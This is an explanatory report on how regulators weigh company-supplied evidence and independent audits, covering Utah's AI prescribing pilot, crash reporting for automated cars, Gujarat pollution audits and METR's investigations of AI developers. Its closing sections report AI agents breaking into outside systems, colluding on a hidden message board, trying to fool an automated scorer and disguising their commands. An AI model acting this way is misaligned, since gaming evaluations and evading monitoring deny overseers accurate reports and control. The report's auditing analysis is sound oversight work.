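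The same review cites a study of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16 percent described actual harm and 4 percent described near misses. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so most of them probably never reached the database. The review found no estimate of AI-related harm with a proper denominator. Its best alternative may be recalls, which affected 43 of 903 AI devices in another study. A recall shows that someone found a fault but doesn't show how many patients the fault hurt.

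### What carries over to chatbots

Harms from chatbots are harder to attribute than drug side effects. A prescriber knows when a patient started taking a drug and at what dose, but nobody prescribes a chatbot. A person may use three chatbots for years before becoming isolated or delusional, and the cause could be unrelated to any of them. Weber and colleagues could search Swiss hospital records because coders had marked certain diagnoses as drug-related. Hospitals do not routinely mark illnesses as chatbot-related.

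An agency could still invite people to report suspected harms. Stanford HAI argues that such a system could start small, without a large new agency. The FDA's figures give that some support. Its seven databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report, though this probably leaves out most of the expense of investigating the reports.

The agency would have to expect the same distortions as in drug-safety reports. A television story about one chatbot could multiply the complaints against it within weeks. A proportional reporting ratio would help, but complaints about ordinary technical faults could hide a signal. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 200 complaints involve self-harm, compared with 1 percent of complaints about its competitors. The ratio is 10. If a login failure then adds 1,800 complaints, self-harm accounts for 20 of 2,000 and the ratio falls to 1.

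Developers with full access to their logs don't have this problem. A drug company knows roughly how many pills it sold but has no record of who took them or what happened next. The operator of a chatbot can count conversations, which gives it a denominator, and can read what the chatbot told each user. When it discovers a new kind of failure, it can also search old conversations for cases that nobody reported, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems.

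These logs are incomplete because users can delete conversations, some business customers pay for their data not to be kept, and a developer that lets people download a model can't see how they use it. Privacy is a good reason not to give an agency all the logs, but Sentinel shows that an agency can get totals without collecting the records.

The harder problem is that chat logs don't record what happens to users after the conversation. If someone stops taking a heart medicine on a chatbot's advice and collapses a month later, the developer has a record of the advice and the hospital has a record of the collapse. The FDA's Sentinel system can connect a prescription with a later heart attack because both generate insurance claims for the same patient, but a chatbot conversation doesn't generate a claim.

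## How company data enter decisions on AI prescribing and automated driving

Outside organizations keep records on the effects of some AI systems. Pharmacies log the drugs they dispense on an AI system's order, and police and insurers record many car crashes. But when Utah suspended some of its rules for AI prescribing, and when federal officials decided how to supervise automated cars, much of their evidence came from the companies they were regulating.

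### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions and offers video visits with doctors for $39. In Utah its AI also handles prescription renewals, which state rules would normally reserve for licensed professionals, so the company needed a regulatory relief agreement. In such a contract, a state suspends some rules for a company that accepts conditions and supplies data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, despite its title. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

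A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI also checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

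The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10 percent of cases in the second phase and move to random sampling in the third. The signed text requires a review of every case in the second phase, and 10 percent is the upper end of its range for the third. The difference matters for rare errors. If five of 1,000 renewals were dangerous, physicians who reviewed every renewal could catch all five, while a random 10 percent sample would have a 59 percent chance of including none (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

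Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI approved and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", so the count depends on spontaneous reports from patients or their doctors. Patients can also complain directly to the state, and Doctronic must show them how before it processes a request.

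### The 99.2 percent claim

Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that Doctronic had arrived with "these statistics on how good their product had been". The company's application, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were two of the study's eight authors.

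The study tested the AI on urgent care, but Utah was about to let it renew prescriptions. An urgent-care clinician decides what to do about a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years still suits them. A good result on urgent care is some evidence of medical competence, but it can't show how often the AI would miss a patient's declining kidney function.

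Agreement on treatment was also a fairly easy standard to meet. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of visits, so in at least 18 percent the two agreed on the treatment but not on the illness. These disagreements may have been harmless, because many minor infections are treated with the same rest and fluids. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1 percent.

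The application adds that no "clinical hallucinations" (medical facts invented by the AI) occurred. With none found in 500 visits, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170 visits, by the usual 95 percent standard. Doctronic said it served tens of thousands of users a day, so even a rate that low could produce many errors.

Utah relied on more than this study when it approved the system. According to Boyd, independent doctors and pharmacists worked on the contract, and the state added many of the safeguards that medical reviewers had suggested.

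### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the same figures and explains that in the other 9 percent the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate 69 percent of the time and overly cautious 31 percent.

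These percentages have different denominators, so the table converts them into cases per 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Considered it overly cautious | 9 |

The physicians agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases. The six cases in which the AI would have renewed a drug too readily matter more for safety than the nine in which it was too careful.

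Fierce Healthcare also reported that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. This figure is higher than the 91 percent because it includes second reviews. When a physician asked for more information about a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. The second physicians therefore sided with the AI in about six of every nine cases they reviewed.

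This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physicians reviewed the objections but not the approvals. Suppose they had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5 percent of them. Both physicians would then have approved only about 86 percent of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.95). *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Second opinions on disputed cases alone can't establish that. Two physicians would have to judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

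The reviewing physicians had licences to protect and may have been conscientious, but they worked for Doctronic, which needed a high agreement rate to reach the next phase. They also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI missed that a patient had recently developed kidney disease, a physician reading its notes might also approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

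In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains that a patient's full medical record can include laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes from a hospital stay, while Surescripts mainly shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled. The office notes that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew drugs without the full record too. It concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline.

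The memorandum also acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users". People who are comfortable with an app and whose condition is stable may be the most likely to try an AI renewal, or the service could attract people who have no regular doctor and haven't had a check-up for years. The agreement rate could change considerably if a different mix of patients used the service.

### Which outcomes nobody measured

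The reported results give little evidence of whether patients were better or worse off. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. The state and the company had agreed to collect core safety data first, and data on costs, public health and particular groups of patients later. The May memorandum describes measures such as adherence and cost as "being tracked", but the published five-month figures are about physicians' opinions.

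Putting safety first is reasonable, but it leaves the state unable to compare benefits with harms. Doctronic argues for the pilot on the grounds that some patients go without medicine because they can't get a renewal in time. Testing that argument would require finding out whether its users took their medicine more regularly than similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the ordinary way.

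The status update also reports that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. This is weak evidence that later phases will be safe, because a physician had approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The pilot is also small. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, 250 renewals would still have a 78 percent chance of including no such case.

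Some of the state's evidence came from an outside team rather than the company's doctors. The team had tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that the system would not dispense controlled substances.

### The medical board's call for suspension

The agreement promised to share performance results with the state's medical board. But the board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the letter to March, but the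 date on the document is April 20.)

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The department invited the board to examine the results as they came in and comment on future proposals. It also complained that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

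That reply fairly answered the demand for an immediate halt, since a physician could still stop any renewal. It didn't answer the objection to phases two and three, when the prescription would reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed it. The American College of Physicians raised that objection in a letter to the board's chair, acknowledging that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase but opposing letting an AI system approve them independently.

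By summer, the state had formed a joint working group with the board and started an independent review of the reported data. The published agreement rates are based on the opinions of the company's own doctors until outsiders have judged the same cases.

### Has Utah relaxed its oversight?

As far as public documents show, Doctronic has not yet moved to fully automated refills. In July the Inquirer reported that the company expected to do so soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one after seven months. The state has since made phase two harder to reach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions within a group of medicines before that group can advance, where previously 250 in total were enough. The office must also approve the move. The agreement was due to end in October 2026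 unless the office extended it.

The new rule prevents Doctronic from using a good record with common blood pressure pills to automate renewals of blood thinners. But the rule counts prescriptions, while the original agreement counted patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users immediately request a second or third renewal, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

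Outsiders' criticism probably did more to change the terms than the company's monthly reports. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs on the published list, and the state has removed two, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford law and health policy professor Michelle Mello, acknowledges that the pilot has meaningful safeguards. But Mello found the contract unclear about who is accountable for injuries, TechTarget reported. In May, the state's AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office proposed deleting the clause and now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The critics could raise these points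 because the state had published the agreement and the list of drugs.

Further improvements to the system could make the early results outdated. After physicians called some of the system's referrals overly cautious, Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A less cautious version might help more patients, but the 91 percent agreement rate describes the earlier version.

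### Nolla and first prescriptions

Utah added three pilots in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In one of them, the company Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne in adults and issue first prescriptions for creams and similar treatments from an approved list.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter conditions for this kind of pilot than Doctronic originally faced. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI never prescribes to a patient whom the rules exclude. Doctronic's original agreement listed the measures the state would examine but didn't set a passing score for any of them.

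A 95 percent requirement works only if the agreement that sets it defines what counts as a match. Doctronic would fail with a rate of 91 percent if only one physician's opinion counts, and pass with 97 percent if approval by either of two physicians is enough.

Nolla must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every case.

### Crash reports for automated cars

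Federal officials started with a broader reporting duty in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order covers cars that drive themselves, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

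A company had to report a crash if a driver-assistance system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle that needed towing. Companies had to report serious crashes within one day of learning about them. Companies that operate driverless cars also had to report minor crashes.

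The order doesn't require proof that the software was at fault, so it avoids the difficult judgements that the incident rules for frontier AI models leave to developers. Even a few reports can be useful. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after four reported crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

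An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed the duty to report crashes. Companies no longer had to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle was towed away, and they had to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the property damage exceeded $1,000. They also got five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The government presented the changes as a way to cut red tape while keeping the reports that matter most for safety.

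By one estimate, 240 of the 2,030 crashes that Tesla had reported (12 percent) would not have qualified under the new rule. Crashes with deaths, hospital visits or airbag deployments must still be reported. But a crash that leaves a car needing a tow truck could usually have injured someone. The change also makes it harder to compare crash totals over time, since Tesla's could fall by about 12 percent even if its cars did not improve.

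### What the public reports leave out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla has routinely asked the agency to withhold all three, while Waymo has generally left its narratives public. NHTSA can read Tesla's full reports, but an outside researcher often can't tell whether the Tesla hit another car or was hit by one.

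The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so NHTSA warns against using the published totals to rank manufacturers. It adds that companies learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint or a lawyer's letter. Tesla's total may therefore look worse by comparison.

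Automatic detection doesn't ensure prompt reporting. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had submitted many reports several months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

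Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, which was a serious failure of its software. Without the dragging, Cruise looked like a bystander to someone else's crash. In meetings with officials the day after the crash, employees tried to play a video that included the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it, and they didn't describe what the officials might have missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video.

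A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not conclude that employees had intended to deceive officials in those meetings. This was selective reporting about a single event. Much of what Cruise reported about the initial collision was accurate, but omitting the dragging changed who seemed responsible for the worst of the danger.

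California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The chief executive resigned in November, and the company later dismissed nine other senior staff. The state's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

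The three penalties total about $2.1 million, compared with the $478 million restructuring charge that followed the accident. Losing its permits and officials' trust hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. Companies would have less reason to report fully if they risked only a fine of that size.

The omission was also unusually easy to discover, because a person was injured, emergency services responded and officials could demand a video. A software error that left no one hurt on a public street would have been much easier to omit.

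### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla has published its own safety figures since 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles driven in Teslas without it. It put the US average at one crash per 702,000 miles. By these figures, cars using Autopilot went about nine times as far between crashes as the average car.

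One objection is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are less frequent because there are no crossings and few pedestrians. In an invented example, everyone, with or without Autopilot, has one crash per 2 million miles on highways and one per 500,000 miles on other roads. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, it will average one crash per 1.54 million miles. If ordinary drivers do only 30 percent of their driving on highways, they will average one per 645,000 miles. Autopilot will appear 2.4 times as safe even though it makes no difference.

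Tesla's crash count also uses a different definition of a crash from the national statistics. Tesla includes only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure is based on police-reported crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. If a third of police-reported crashes involved an airbag, the useless system in the example would look about seven times as safe as ordinary driving.

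Teslas are also newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. They have modern brakes and automatic emergency braking, and their owners may differ from other drivers in age and income. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla data for road type and drivers' ages, most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage over Teslas driven without it disappeared.

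Autopilot may well make driving safer, and none of this evidence shows that it makes driving more dangerous, but a comparison with all US driving can't measure the benefit. Tesla's figures also come from a human and a machine working together, since the driver is supposed to take over when the system makes a mistake. They are therefore poor evidence for how the same software would perform without a driver.

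In November 2025 Tesla introduced separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with clearer definitions. It claimed about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. It also gave a separate figure for non-highway driving, which addresses part of the objection about road type. Outsiders would still need crash and mileage data by road type and model year to check the result.

### Waymo's comparisons

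Waymo, which Alphabet owns, also produces most of the research on its own safety. Its methods address several of the problems in Tesla's figures. Kristofer Kusano and other researchers, most of them at Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the country, and counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used.

The studies also adjust for crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. NHTSA has estimated that these make up about 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage. The adjustment favours Waymo, but there is a good reason for it. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, so comparing its record with raw police data would be unfair. Waymo also gives results for airbag deployments and serious injuries, where underreporting by humans is less of a problem.

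By June 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 96 million miles without a human driver. The company estimated that the cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and the estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes was still about 90 percent.

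Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims from other people, so the study didn't depend on Waymo to decide what counted as a crash. Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. Based on 500,000 claims against human drivers, the researchers would have expected 78 and 26, which is a reduction of 88 and 92 percent. The reductions were almost as large, 86 and 90 percent, when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent car models, so newer vehicles can't explain most of the benefit.

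Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent, allowing for chance alone. Even 72 percent would be substantial. Both claims were unresolved when the study appeared, so Waymo might turn out not to be liable for either.

Several criticisms remain:

- Waymo employees carried out much of the research, and they chose the benchmarks. Swiss Re also has a commercial interest in insuring automated cars.
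- Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a car that was exactly average would have a 22 percent chance of driving 127 million miles without one.
- Most of the results come from city streets in places with mild weather. They say less about snow or about highways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025.
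- Waymo's taxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This could lower the injury rate without making the driving any better.
- The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It is the right benchmark for the effect on public safety, but a lower crash rate doesn't mean that Waymo outperforms a careful driver.

Crash statistics also omit dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. In late 2025, the Austin school district told NHTSA that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. Waymo issued a software recall in December. The company's favourable injury figures did not reveal the problem, which was discovered partly because the buses had their own cameras.

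### Why some self-reported evidence is more credible

Waymo's evidence deserves more trust than Tesla's or Doctronic's largely because of its design. The companies in these two cases all had a commercial interest in the results, so motive can't explain the difference.

| Evidence | Amount of use | Comparison | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's first five months | Renewal requests, in a small pilot | Opinions of the company's own physicians | The agreement and summary results; a review of the data has begun |
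| Tesla's Autopilot figures | Miles per crash, without a breakdown by road | All US driving | Federal crash reports with most narratives withheld |
| Waymo's crash studies | Driverless miles by city | Human drivers in the same areas on similar roads | Federal crash reports with narratives |
| Waymo's insurance study | Driverless miles | Insured human drivers, including those with recent cars | Claims that other people filed |

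The most valuable safeguard against selective reporting is probably a record that the company doesn't control. A driver whose car Waymo damages will file a claim, so the company would have difficulty hiding many crashes. Doctronic's pilot has no equivalent record yet, because it doesn't routinely link hospital records to the AI's decisions.

Company data also need a fair comparison. Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but additional miles can't correct for differences in roads or in the definition of a crash. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would be more informative if the state knew how often two independent physicians agree on ordinary renewals. The AI may be as good as a physician at this task if they also agree about 91 percent of the time, but it is noticeably worse if they agree 99 percent of the time.

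A company with detailed records of a crash may still not report it candidly. Cruise had video, sensor data and more than 100 employees who knew what had happened, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

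## Independent audits and investigations

An independent audit could catch an omission like Cruise's, but developers usually choose and often pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The best experimental evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could lose them for filing false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

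*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

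1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the engineers. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

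If a random fifth of the readings are repeated, an auditor who invented ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. For 73 percent of the factories, the auditors had reported readings just under the limit, which would comply without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

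The new system cut that share to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Factories subject to the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest ones made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

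The reform made no significant difference to how many factories submitted audits. In each year, between 26 and 36 percent of the factories in each group submitted none. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others chose to risk a penalty. Making auditors more honest doesn't provide information about factories they never visit.

### Which parts could work for AI

Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could reread a random fifth of the incident reports an auditor had examined, without telling the auditor or the developer in advance which ones. An agency could also plant known errors among the records and see whether the auditor found them.

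Paying auditors centrally would require a levy on developers and a fee high enough to cover the work. Assigning auditors at random would require a pool of qualified ones. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas METR carried out every AI investigation described below, once with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, because two competent people can get similar results when they measure emissions from the same chimney but may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous.

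Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package and think they depend on each other, so legislators who copied only one part couldn't count on the same results. For instance, a central fund wouldn't stop factories from looking for a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some weaker evidence that it helped by itself.

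Gujarat's regulator also acted on violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports would probably have had less effect on pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

The largest difference between auditing factory emissions and auditing AI developers is access to independent evidence. An engineer can measure a factory's emissions with a probe in the chimney, without trusting the company's records, but someone auditing an AI developer for selective reporting has to work mostly from records that the developer created, stored and handed over.

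### What an auditor needs to see

To detect selection, an auditor needs the material from which the developer chose what to publish:

- every test run on a given model, with dates and settings, including runs that staff abandoned or repeated
- every event that staff or automated monitors flagged, including those the company decided weren't incidents, and the reasons for each decision
- the original transcripts, at least for a sample that the auditor picks
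- earlier drafts of public reports, and the material that the company removed
- a record of what the company has deleted, and when

A developer could leave items off these lists, so the auditor also needs a way to test whether they are complete. One method is to start from records kept by another system. Every test run uses computing power, for example, so an auditor could pick 100 entries from the computing bills and ask for the matching test results. If eight entries have no match, the developer has either lost some records or withheld them.

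Investigators may also need to search the data from a model's training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to have this access after an AI agent misbehaves, so they can find out how often similar incidents occurred earlier. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This work would show whether the incident was isolated or whether there were others that never became public.

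### How many records to check

Auditors can check a developer's incident count without reading every event. Suppose the developer's monitors flag a million events, and staff classify 1,000 as incidents and dismiss the rest. If staff were wrong about 1 percent of the dismissed events, the developer missed almost 10,000 incidents, about ten times as many as it reported.

If 1 percent of dismissed events were dismissed by mistake, an auditor who reads *n* of them at random has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of finding at least one mistake. For 300 events, that chance is about 95 percent. A sample of 300 works about as well for 100 million events as for 100,000.

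Measuring the problem takes a larger sample than detecting it. If auditors find three mistakes in 300 events, the true error rate could be between 0.2 and 2.9 percent, or about 2,000 to 29,000 missed incidents. If auditors recognise only 60 percent of the misclassified events they read, they would need to read about 500 events to have the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Random samples are nearly useless for finding very rare events. Anthropic's first scan for intrusions found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had a 0.6 percent chance of including any of them. An auditor would have had to read about 89,000 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance. Auditors should therefore run targeted searches of all the records to find rare, severe failures, and use random samples to check routine decisions.

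Neither method can find anything in records the auditor never receives. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts for that scan, and the agent missed the set containing a fourth incident. The incident was discovered only while staff were gathering records for METR, which suggests that preparing for an outside review can be useful even before the reviewers read anything.

### The investigation at OpenAI

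After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and both organisations published their findings on August 26. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13, an 18-day window that OpenAI defined, and seven questions about what the agents did and why. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned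 to prevent another.

Those limits excluded much of what a regulator would want to know. The review period began a month after OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs and ended three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so it left out OpenAI's response. METR also didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, though several OpenAI researchers told it that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May.

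The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. OpenAI had said in July that its models were looking for the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible to solve honestly.

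The investigation also shows that findings can depend heavily on who selects the records. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a collection tends to leave out agents that used the message board but never joined the attack, so it can't show how common participation was among the board's users. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR then substantially revised its report.

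To test whether the new collection was complete, the team randomly picked 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the collection covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is the same kind of check as comparing test results with computing bills.

Two problems remained that auditors of AI will probably face again. One was that the agents had tried to falsify their records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, they disguised some of the commands they ran, though METR found only small, obvious experiments. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

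The other problem was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the team had AI assistants do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and one failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials had been malicious. METR didn't catch the assistants lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

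METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. That seems right about the cooperation, since OpenAI could have refused to hand over more data. The terms set a weaker precedent, because the company under investigation chose the dates and ruled out questions about its own conduct.

### The reviews at Anthropic

METR's October review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* was much smaller. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", since they read the company's internal version of the report but none of the records behind it. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because they found Anthropic's training or safeguards persuasive.

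That reason is less reassuring than the conclusion, because it will stop applying once models become capable enough. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A headline reporting only the agreement would have been quite misleading.

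The review also directly compares what a developer tells the public with what it writes for itself, which is rare. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in this case selection made the safeguards look better. But the reviewers couldn't compare the internal report with the company's logs, so they may have missed earlier selection in what went into that report.

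METR has had better terms on other occasions. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. By November 2026, METR also had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right in its assessment of Anthropic's research speedup and also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't judge the missing evidence, but they know it exists and roughly what it concerns.

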